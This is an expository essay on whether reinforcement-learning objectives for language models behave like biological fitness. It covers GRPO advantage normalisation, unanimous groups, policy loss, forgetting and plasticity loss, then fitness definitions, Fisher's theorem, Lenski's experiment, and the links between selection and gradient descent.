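If one of eight attempts at a mathematics problem is correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong attempt gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

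| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in every row. Its effect on the parameters is seven times as strong when it is the only success as when it is one of seven successes, and it has no effect when every attempt succeeds. The reward rule is the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from how well the policy does on the problem.

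Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. If the groups are large, the average update for a prompt is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's chance of solving it. This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of the gradient of p. The new objective is still a fixed function of θ, but it gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues subtracted only the mean.

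Neither version gets a learning signal from a group in which all rewards are equal. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This chance is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.99. As a policy comes to solve its training problems reliably, fewer groups in each batch therefore provide a signal. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts the policy solved on every attempt kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts and a noisier gradient.

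### What to do with unanimous groups

DAPO's remedy is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling new prompts until the batch is full. The developers trained a policy from a 32-billion-parameter base model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. When they added this "dynamic sampling" to a system that already had their other improvements, the score rose from 42 to 50. That was the largest gain from any single addition, but dynamic sampling was added last, and its gain might have been smaller or larger in another order.

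Training favours problems of middling difficulty mainly because of the factor p(1 − p), which gives little weight to hard problems that the policy rarely solves. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to the filter, but a unanimous group would have contributed nothing anyway, so discarding it makes the average step longer without changing its expected direction. *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of attempts to the prompt, so that hard problems get a better chance of producing a mixed group.

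Extra sampling can be expensive. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calculates that, with groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9, training needs about 1.76 times as many attempts for each useful group as it would if every group were useful. Another option is to keep trying the same problem until there is at least one success and one failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the expected number of attempts is then

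1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The paper also warns that published learning curves can hide how many attempts were needed, because they usually count updates but not the attempts the program threw away.

The benefit varies between tasks. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality and found that 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) were unanimous. Resampling removed them all. The model's ratings then correlated slightly better with the correct ones (by 0.006 on one measure and 0.008 on another), but training needed 87% more attempts and about 40% more time. The developers went back to ordinary GRPO. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts on which the policy recently had mixed results. This sharply reduced unanimous groups and raised accuracy faster, but accuracy later levelled off and ended close to the baseline's.

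Prompt replay makes the mix of prompts depend on the current policy, so the objective changes as the policy learns. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) leaves that mix unchanged and spreads the attempts within a group more evenly over the possible responses, which also makes unanimous groups rarer.

Some methods give unanimous groups a new source of reward. *Prism-GRPO* trains robot policies and scores how well the robot performed the task as well as whether it succeeded, so eight successful attempts can still receive different rewards. The paper argues that improving quality also tends to improve success, but the policy is now maximising something other than the success rate. *EmoGavel* (2026) handles groups in which every answer is wrong by adding the correct answer and giving it a positive advantage, which is larger when the model was less confident in that answer. This is close to supervised learning.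 It restores the strong push on badly wrong answers that REINFORCE lacks, but like supervised learning it requires a known correct answer.

### Why the policy loss does not show progress

Training software for reinforcement learning usually records a number called the policy loss. A reader used to supervised training would expect it to fall as the model improves. Leaving aside some safeguards against large updates, the GRPO loss for a group of G responses is

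loss = −(1/G) Σ_i ρ_i A_i

where A_i is the advantage of response i, and ρ_i is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. On fresh samples the two policies are the same, so every ρ_i is 1 and the loss is minus the average advantage. That average is zero by construction. With one success in eight it is (2.65 − 7 × 0.38)/8, which is zero apart from rounding, and with seven successes it is zero again. The loss therefore has the same value for a policy that solves 12.5% of its problems and for one that solves 87.5%.

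The gradient is usually not zero, because it depends on how each ρ_i would change with the parameters, so training can keep improving the policy for weeks while the loss stays near zero. If the program makes several updates before it collects new responses, the ratios move away from 1 and the loss moves away from zero, but this reflects how far the policy has moved since it generated the responses.

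Other details can also change the recorded loss. DAPO averages over tokens, so long responses count for more. The loss on fresh samples is zero if all eight responses are equally long, but about 0.18 if the single success is 1,000 tokens long and each of the seven failures is 2,000. The original GRPO also adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It starts at zero and grows as the policy changes, so the total loss can rise while the policy improves.

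A control experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows why engineers need a measure other than policy loss. They trained a model with rewards of 0 and 1 assigned at random, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or got worse. The advantages within each group still averaged zero, so the policy loss could have been zero in this run just as in a successful one.

Engineers can track the average reward and the accuracy on held-out problems instead. The average reward estimates J(θ) only if the program computes it before filtering. Filtering removes the problems that the policy always solves, so an average computed afterwards leaves out much of the policy's progress.

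### Forgetting

When the training objective changes, training on the new one need not preserve what the model learned under the old one. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss is (θ − 1)² on the first task and (θ + 1)² on the second. Training on the first task brings θ to 1, where the loss on that task is zero. Training on the second then brings θ to −1, and the loss on the first task rises to 4. Training on both at once would settle at θ = 0, with a loss of 1 on each.

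Real networks have many parameters and can often handle both tasks, but only if the training encourages it. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a digit and then to add two, and it quickly lost the sums it had learned first. This problem is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

Moving between training stages has milder effects in a modern language model. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9 during preference tuning. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded following instructions, raised it to 88.2. The failed attempt to continue supervised fine-tuning did more damage, lowering the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.0 to 55.1. Forgetting may not be the only cause, since the new examples may also have taught the model worse habits.

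Mixing old and new tasks reduces the risk but can limit how much the model improves on each task. Ettinger and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then on a mixture without mathematics, and got worse results than with their usual mixture. In a separate experiment, they trained one model on four kinds of task together. It improved on all four, but less on each than a model trained only on that kind.

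Changing the objective can still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. Ettinger and colleagues compared versions of their 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through different training stages, and the full sequence did best. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave an average of 70.1 on ten benchmarks. Adding preference tuning raised this to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so small differences mean little.

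### Loss of plasticity

A model can also become worse at learning new things, even if it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. In experiments with handwritten digits, they found that networks tend to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner. One of their remedies was to reset units that had become almost inactive.

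Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. They built eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly the copy's validation loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

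Learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese at first. The area under the loss curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster, shrank by 0.5% for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Later the trend reversed in every model. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle onwards, and the model with 83 million parameters from the seventh. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after about

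T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the number of parameters therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

To test whether the changing objective was responsible, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest sizes they tested in this way (5, 12 and 27 million parameters) on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also lost plasticity. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial ability to learn Vietnamese after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The changing objective seems to have sped up that model's decline, but was not necessary for it.

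The cause of the decline is unclear. The models' parameters tended to grow, and many units became almost inactive, including more than 95% of those in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model. But of the three models for which the researchers described these changes in detail, the smallest, with 12 million parameters, had the most severe decline, and its inactive units did not increase steadily after the fifth cycle. No single measurement tracked the loss of plasticity in all the models.

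The effects were also small, and the models were much smaller than those people use. Extrapolating the formula to a billion parameters puts the start of the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this roughly fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of about that size responded less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the K2-Horizon model, with 3.8 billion such parameters, the formula gives about 5.4 trillion tokens, but its developers pretrained it on 22 trillion and still improved it in later stages. Either the formula fails at that size, or a model can be well past the start of the decline and still have plenty of capacity to learn.

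## Is fitness a stable criterion?

An engineer can check whether a training objective has changed by reloading old parameters and measuring the loss again. Biologists can run a similar check on organisms that survive freezing. They thaw an old genotype (the set of gene variants an organism carries) and see whether it still leaves as many offspring as before. Researchers have done this with bacteria for decades. But biologists use "fitness" for several quantities, and what the check shows depends on which one they mean.

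### One word, several quantities

*One Locus Models of Selection*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, defines absolute fitness as the expected number of offspring of an individual with a given genotype. Relative fitness is that number divided by the absolute fitness of a reference type. Sotala's moths had absolute fitnesses of 3 for the light type and 4 for the dark. With the dark type as the reference, their relative fitnesses are 0.75 and 1. Either pair of numbers predicts the same mix of moths in the next generation, because the mix depends only on the ratio between the two fitnesses.

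Neither absolute nor relative fitness is enough alone. If one type of moth had a constant absolute fitness of 3 and another had 4, fifty moths of each type would have about 930,000 descendants in total after seven generations. Real populations run short of food or space long before that, and their absolute fitness drops. Relative fitness avoids this problem, but Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that models built on it set the population size from outside the model. A population in such a model cannot die out, however badly its members do.

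Expected fitness also differs from realised fitness. A dark moth that flies into a candle before laying any eggs has a realised fitness of zero, although its expected fitness was 4. If "the fittest" meant the organisms that left the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the need for a definition that protects evolutionary theory from this charge of tautology. Defining fitness as an expectation helps because the fittest organisms can then leave fewer offspring than others by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads eight times out of ten.

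But even the expected number of offspring does not settle a type's fate. Suppose that a single mutant with fitness 1 + s appears in a large population of constant size, where everyone else has fitness 1. For small s, its lineage escapes early extinction with a probability of about

2s/σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With an advantage of 1% and a variance of 1, the chance is 2%. With a variance of 4 it is 0.5%, although the expected number of offspring is the same.

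Finally, individual and inclusive fitness can change in opposite directions. Suppose a ground squirrel's alarm call reduces the caller's expected offspring by 0.5 and lets its full sister raise 1.5 more. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so the caller's inclusive fitness includes half of those 1.5 offspring. The call lowers the caller's individual fitness by 0.5 but raises its inclusive fitness by 0.25, so a gene for calling can spread.

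### Can a single definition cover every case?

The philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004) that fitness is not a stable criterion. They distinguished Darwin's idea of how well an organism suits its surroundings from the reproductive rates that population geneticists calculate. They also doubted that any one formula for those rates could predict evolutionary change across all life histories.

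When generations overlap, two types can have the same number of offspring per lifetime but grow at different rates. Smith and colleagues describe organisms that give birth at rate b and die at rate d. The average lifespan is 1/d, so an individual has b/d offspring on average, while its lineage grows at the rate b − d. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, an individual has two offspring and its lineage grows at 0.1. A type with double those rates also has two offspring per lifetime, but its lineage grows at 0.2, so it takes over an expanding population. In a shrinking population, the slower type can have the advantage. If b is 0.1 and d is 0.2, a lineage declines at 0.1, while a type with double those rates declines at 0.2. Both have half an offspring per lifetime, so lifetime offspring doesn't distinguish the two types in either case.

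Smith and colleagues found a sharper conflict between two sensible measures of success when they simulated annual plants whose seeds can either germinate or wait in the soil. In 5% of years, drought prevented the plants from producing any new seeds. A newcomer's long-run growth rate was highest when about 80% of its seeds germinated each year. Its chance of surviving the first 20 generations was highest at a much lower germination rate, because more seeds stayed safely in the ground. The simulated populations were deliberately tiny, which exaggerates the role of chance.

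There are two replies to Ariew and Lewontin, and they differ in how much they concede. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, answers the problem of overlapping generations with an idea from Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics. Fisher gave each age a "reproductive value", which reflects how much an individual of that age can still be expected to contribute to future generations. If v is the usual value for an individual's age, and W is the expected value of its surviving self and its new offspring one season later, its fitness at that moment is

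(W − v)/v

Suppose an animal with v = 2 has a 50% chance of surviving to an age at which v is also 2, and expects three newborns with v = 0.5 each. Then W = 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and its fitness is 0.25. This calculation puts survival and reproduction on one scale, but it does not determine whether a desert plant should maximise its growth rate or its chance of persisting.

Smith and colleagues accept that there are many definitions of fitness but deny that this is a confusion. They argue that a model should start from rates of birth, death and growth, and then derive whichever long-term quantity suits the question. This seems right, and it makes the objection much weaker. It also means fitness is less like a loss function than it first appeared, because a loss function has one formula and ranks any two models in one way.

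### Constant fitnesses and Fisher's theorem

Fitness looks most like a fixed objective when each type's fitness never changes. If we treat the moths as two types that breed true, the number of dark moths per light moth grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the ratio after seven generations is (4/3)⁷ = 7.49, so 88% of the moths are dark, as in the earlier example. Mean fitness rises from 3.5 to 3.88 over those generations and approaches 4 in later ones.

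Fisher published a general result about such changes in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For populations with separate generations, it says

increase in mean fitness due to changes in gene frequencies = σ²_A / mean fitness

Here σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation in fitness explained by giving each allele (gene variant) its own average effect and adding these effects up.

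The theorem holds exactly for the moths. At the start the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 3.5, so mean fitness should rise by 0.071. In the next generation four out of seven moths are dark, and the mean is 3.571. By the seventh generation the variance has fallen to 0.104 and the next gain is only 0.027. A dark moth still has one more surviving offspring than a light one, but few light moths remain for it to replace.

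A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can never lower mean fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright read it in roughly this way and pictured populations climbing towards peaks on a landscape. Fisher rejected that reading, and Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains what it misses. In an organism with two copies of each gene, write the fitness of a genotype with alleles i and j as

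W_ij = β_i + β_j + ε

where β_i is the average effect of allele i, and ε is whatever the sum fails to capture. The values of β are the ones that make the squared errors as small as possible across the current population. If P_i is the frequency of allele i, mean fitness is then 2ΣP_iβ_i. With a prime for the next generation, the full change in mean fitness is

2Σ(P′_iβ′_i − P_iβ_i)

but the left side of Fisher's theorem is only

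2Σ(P′_i − P_i)β_i

The theorem uses the new frequencies and the old average effects. It remains true if the effects also change, but then it describes only part of the change in mean fitness.

### Soot and clean air

A gene's average effect on fitness can change when the environment changes. Naturalists recorded a dark peppered moth in Manchester in 1848, when industrial smoke was blackening the trees, and by 1895 about 98% of the city's peppered moths were dark. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, and the dark form later became rare again.

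The biologist Michael Majerus tested whether birds could account for the decline. Between 2001 and 2007 he released nearly 5,000 moths in an unpolluted area near Cambridge and recorded which ones disappeared. Laurence Cook and colleagues published the results in 2012, after Majerus's death. They found that dark moths were about 10% less likely than light ones to survive each day.

In the toy example, clean air might swap the two fitnesses, giving light moths 4 and dark moths 3. Seven generations of clean air would then bring the share of dark moths from 88% back to 50%. The gene for dark colouring is the same, but it now lowers fitness instead of raising it.

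### When rivals are part of the environment

Fitness can change even if nothing outside the population does. In frequency-dependent selection, a trait's fitness depends on how common it and competing traits are, so a trait that spreads changes both its own fitness and that of its rivals.

Suppose that animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 offspring each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, the expected fitnesses are

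cooperator: 3x

defector: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Defectors have higher fitness than cooperators by 1 + x, where x is the share of cooperators. This difference is positive for every x, so defectors always spread. As they do, mean fitness, which is 1 + 3x − x², falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
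|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Fisher's theorem holds even here. In the first generation, the variance in fitness is 0.325. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives 0.112, which is how much mean fitness would have risen if cooperators had kept their fitness of 2.70 and defectors their 4.60. But the spread of defectors lowers the fitness of both types, which reduces mean fitness by 0.187. Overall, mean fitness falls by about 0.075.

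The defectors win permanently, but competition between some bacteria has no overall winner. Certain strains of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, make a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains grow faster than the producers because making the toxin slows growth. Sensitive strains grow faster still because resistance also slows growth. Producers therefore beat sensitive bacteria, sensitive bacteria beat resistant ones, and resistant ones beat producers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

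Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this cycle in *Local Dispersal Promotes Biodiversity in a Real-Life Game of Rock–Paper–Scissors* (2002). They grew all three strains together in shaken flasks and on the surface of plates, and moved them regularly to fresh medium. In the flasks, the producers wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. On plates where the researchers preserved the pattern of the colonies at each transfer, all three strains survived, and their patches shifted across the surface as one strain displaced another. When the researchers mixed the bacteria before each transfer, diversity collapsed as it had in the flasks.

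So the fitness of resistance varies even when food and temperature are constant. It depends on the neighbouring organisms and, in this experiment, on whether the flask was shaken.

### Twelve flasks

An experiment that Richard Lenski began in February 1988 is probably the nearest thing evolutionary biology has to a fixed criterion. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells, each in its own flask with a small amount of glucose and no predators, immigrants or seasonal changes. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next transfer.

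The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive the ancestor and have it compete with its descendants in one flask for a day. They then divide the growth rate of the evolved bacteria by that of the ancestor. A result of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria doubled 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor. The frozen ancestor gives every generation the same point of comparison, as a fixed set of opponents does in self-play.

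By this measure, fitness rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly, reaching an average of about 1.7 after 50,000 generations. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which rises without limit but ever more slowly. The power law fitted the data better, and when they fitted both curves to only the early data, it also predicted the later measurements better. There was no sign of a peak after 50,000 generations in the same medium, though a curve cannot prove that fitness will rise forever.

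The constant conditions and rising score are good evidence that fitness is a stable objective when the bacteria are compared with their ancestor. Inside the flasks, however, the bacteria have not all been evolving towards the same thing.

One population split within the first several thousand generations into two lineages, which form large and small colonies when spread on a plate. The large type grows faster on glucose and releases by-products. The small type is better at using these by-products and at surviving once the glucose is gone. Each type increases when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution over 60,000 Generations* (Good et al., 2017) sequenced samples from all twelve populations and found that such long-lasting coexistence had arisen in most of them, and that the genes under selection changed over time.

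The medium had contained citrate as an additive from the first day, but the ancestor could not eat it in the presence of oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in a different population evolved the ability to do so, and that population grew several times larger. The recipe for the medium had not changed, but it now provided much more food for the bacteria that could eat citrate.

Alejandro Couce and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Fitness Effects of Mutations through Long-Term Bacterial Evolution*, disrupted genes across the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants from up to 50,000 generations later, and measured the effect of each disruption. The share of harmful disruptions changed little, but beneficial ones became much rarer, and which disruptions helped, and by how much, changed quickly. Some genes that were essential to the ancestor became dispensable, while others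 became essential. The same mutation's effect on fitness can therefore change as the rest of the genome evolves, even if the medium stays the same.

In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (2024), Joao Ascensao and colleagues separated the coexisting types and let one of them evolve alone. A second type repeatedly evolved again, and the two coexisted because each did better when rare. This suggests that the split did not happen by chance. A population that adapts to glucose makes it possible for other bacteria to live on what it leaves behind. The long-term evolution experiment, now in Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, passed 80,000 generations in 2024.

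### Does selection maximise fitness?

Ecologists often predict how an animal will behave by asking what would maximise its fitness, and the predictions can be very good. Most population geneticists doubt that theory justifies this method. Alan Grafen has spent much of his career trying to justify it. His "Formal Darwinism" project links equations for changes in gene frequency to the mathematics of optimal choice, aiming to show when organisms should act as if trying to maximise their fitness. In his 2018 paper, he leaves maximisation aside and defends the weaker claim that natural selection is always an improving process.

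Grafen's argument depends on dividing the change in mean fitness into parts and leaving out the changes that come from reshuffling genes. Suppose that plants with two copies of the same allele grow 12 cm tall, those with two different alleles grow 10 cm tall, and all are equally fertile. If every plant starts with two different alleles and fertilises itself, half of the offspring will have two identical alleles. Mean height rises from 10 to 11 cm without any selection. Mean fitness can shift for the same reason, and Grafen argues that selection does not cause such a shift.

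He also removes the effect of later changes in each genotype's fitness, which in the cooperator example is the loss of 0.187. He reasons that selection works without foresight, so its effect at a given moment cannot include how the new population will then change everyone's fitness. That leaves the quantity in Fisher's theorem, an increase of 0.112. On this view, selection improves fitness at every instant, even while the population's mean fitness falls towards 1.

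Birch accepts the mathematics but disputes calling Fisher's quantity the effect of selection. Selection made defectors more common, which lowered everyone's fitness, so it seems arbitrary to attribute the gain to selection and the loss to something else. One could reply that Fisher's quantity is the effect of selection in a constant environment, if "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes. Birch answers that when fitness depends on those frequencies, selection cannot act in a constant environment, because it changes the frequencies by acting.

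Grafen's definition is useful for measuring selection at a single moment, and the foresight argument is a good reason to want such a measure. But Birch's objection seems decisive against the definition as an account of where a population is going, because a long series of instantaneous improvements can leave every member worse off.

The claim that evolution maximises fitness is stronger than the claim that it improves fitness, and it has several versions. Birch separates claims about the mean fitness of a population from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about the direction it moves.

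| | Where evolution stops | While it is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection pushes mean fitness up |
| Individual | Every organism has the best available trait | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

The example of the defectors refutes both claims about the population, but not the claim about where individuals end up. When everyone defects, a defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator would get 0, so each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

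Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for the claims about individuals. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. If the fitnesses are 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two, the allele settles at a frequency of one in nine under random mating. Mean fitness is then as high as random mating allows, yet only about 20% of people have the fittest genotype, while 79% have no protection and 1% have the disease. Carriers cannot reliably pass on their advantage, because on average only half the children of two carriers are carriers.

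One defence is that such equilibria are only temporary. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before it reaches the end of the line. A new mutation might protect against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease, and the population would then leave its current equilibrium. At the final stop, every organism would have the best trait available given what the others do.

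This may well happen for many traits, but Birch points out that it takes time as well as suitable mutations. He cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose version of the result requires selection on a trait to stay the same while the population moves slowly from one stop to the next. The defence therefore assumes a constant criterion, so it cannot be evidence for one. Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Formal Darwinism establishes a general principle of maximisation. He suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved.

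### What stays the same

One rule does stay constant, which is that types that leave more descendants become more common. It holds in sooty air and clean air, and among cooperators and defectors. But it is true almost by arithmetic, and we can't use it to tell whether dark wings, cooperation or resistance to a toxin is an advantage without specifying the conditions.

Fitness can be treated as a fixed function if it takes the conditions as an input. In F(g, e), g is the genotype and e is everything else that matters, including the soot, the rivals and the rest of the genome. A dark moth on a black tree then has the same expected fitness in any century. But an evolving population faces a different function of g whenever e changes, and the population often causes that change itself. The expected score in self-play is fixed in the same sense, while each learner's target still changes with its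 opponent.

Even in Lenski's flasks, fitness is not a stationary objective, because it depends on how common each type is. If a researcher adds a few of the small-colony bacteria to a flask full of the large type, their share grows, but if they start as the great majority, it shrinks. The medium is identical in both flasks, and in both the type that leaves more descendants spreads.

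## Are gradient descent and natural selection the same process?

Even if a population's fitness function keeps changing, the population could still respond to it in each generation the way a model responds to its loss. Several formal results support this, but their assumptions differ widely and most concern a single step.

### Lande's equation

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande worked out how selection changes the average traits of a population. His equation closely resembles the gradient-descent update:

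selection: Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

gradient descent: Δθ = −η∇L

Here z̄ is the list of trait averages, such as average fur thickness and ear length, and Δz̄ is its change in one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ln W̄ is how fast the logarithm of mean fitness rises as each average increases. G measures how much each trait varies for genetic reasons and how strongly the traits vary together. So z̄ corresponds to θ, G to the learning rate η, and ln W̄ to −L.

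Suppose fur thickness has a genetic variance of 4 square millimetres, and ln W̄ rises by 0.05 for each extra millimetre of average thickness. Average thickness then grows by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 mm in one generation. It would grow by only 0.1 mm with half the variance, and not at all with none, however useful thicker fur might be.

When there are several traits, G is a matrix, and selection on one trait can also change another. Suppose ear length also has a variance of 4, and shorter ears are slightly better in the cold, with a slope of −0.01 per millimetre. If genes for thick fur tend to lengthen the ears, giving a covariance of 2, average ear length changes by 2 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.06 mm, so the ears get longer even though selection favours shorter ones. Plain gradient descent cannot do this, because it multiplies every slope by the same η.

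The logarithm is there because only relative fitness matters. Doubling everyone's fitness adds a constant to ln W̄, which doesn't change the gradient, just as adding a constant to a loss doesn't change training.

A bigger difference is that an engineer chooses η, while selection itself changes G, which is a property of the population. In the moth example, the variance shrinks as dark moths take over, and once every moth is dark, selection can't change their colour any further until a new mutation appears.

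### The Price equation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the selection term from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let q_i be the share of type i in the population, z_i its trait value, and w_i its fitness relative to the average, so that the mean of w is 1. With a prime for the next generation, q_i′ = w_i q_i, and the average trait changes by

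Δz̄ = Σ q_i′z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′z_i gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i)z_i + Σ q_i′(z_i′ − z_i)

The first sum is the change that occurs because some types become more common. The second is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. Since q_i′ − q_i equals q_i(w_i − 1), the first sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait. If offspring match their parents on average, the second sum is zero, which leaves

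Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × β

where β is the slope of the straight line that best predicts relative fitness from the trait. If the types differ only slightly, β approaches the slope of log fitness at the population's average, and the formula becomes the one-trait version of Lande's equation.

We can check this with the moths. Let z be 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a light one. With equal numbers of each, the variance is 0.25. The relative fitnesses are 4/3.5 and 3/3.5, so β is their difference, 0.286. Multiplying the variance by β predicts that the share of dark moths will rise by 0.071, from 50% to 57%, which matches the actual change.

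Frank goes on to write a much wider class of learning methods in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M changes the length or direction of the step. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries over part of the earlier movement. The noise ξ is random and averages to zero. In natural selection, M is the matrix of variances and covariances. In Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, M is the inverse of the curvature. Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, uses M to adapt the step size for each parameter and b to add momentum.

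Many methods fit Frank's law, but almost anything would, because b and ξ can absorb whatever is left over. Frank calls it a notational partition of change and "not an empirical hypothesis". The law also allows f to be the slope of different functions at different times.

### Gradient descent by mutation

A more specific claim is that blind mutation can have the same effect as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved this for a single neural network, without any population, in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their program adds a small random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every parameter and measures the new loss. It then applies what physicists call the Metropolis rule. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen, and if the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β now sets how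 strict the rule is.

The program never calculates a gradient. But on a small enough scale the loss is a straight slope, so half of all mutations go downhill, and the program keeps every one of them. It rejects some of the uphill half, and rejects more of them where the slope is steeper. The average change per mutation is therefore downhill:

average change = −(βσ²/2)∇U

where U is the loss, so βσ²/2 acts as the learning rate.

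In the one-parameter toy model, where the slope was −0.9, setting σ to 0.01 and β to 10 gives a learning rate of 0.0005. Each attempted mutation then adds 0.00045 to θ on average. The single gradient step in that example added 0.45, so it takes about 1,000 attempted mutations to move θ as far. Over those attempts, randomness typically shifts θ by about 0.3 in either direction.

If the program accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its speed is σ/√(2π) per mutation however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of each step. The loss is the same fixed function under both rules, but movement slows on shallow slopes only under the earlier rule.

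The proof requires very small mutations, but the effect also appeared in simulations with larger ones, in both shallow and deep networks. Schemes in which populations of networks exchange parameters do not in general follow plain gradient descent.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, stay closer to biology. They start from the Gillespie–Orr model, in which selection is strong and mutation is so rare that each new mutation can spread before the next one arrives. They also assume that each organism has a single copy of its genome. The corresponding algorithm tries N random changes of limited size and keeps the best.

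If the loss surface is smooth and its gradient is not zero, the surface is nearly a tilted plane at a small scale, so the lowest point within a given distance lies in the steepest downhill direction. As N grows without limit and the permitted distance shrinks to zero, the chosen step converges to the one stochastic gradient descent takes on the same minibatch.

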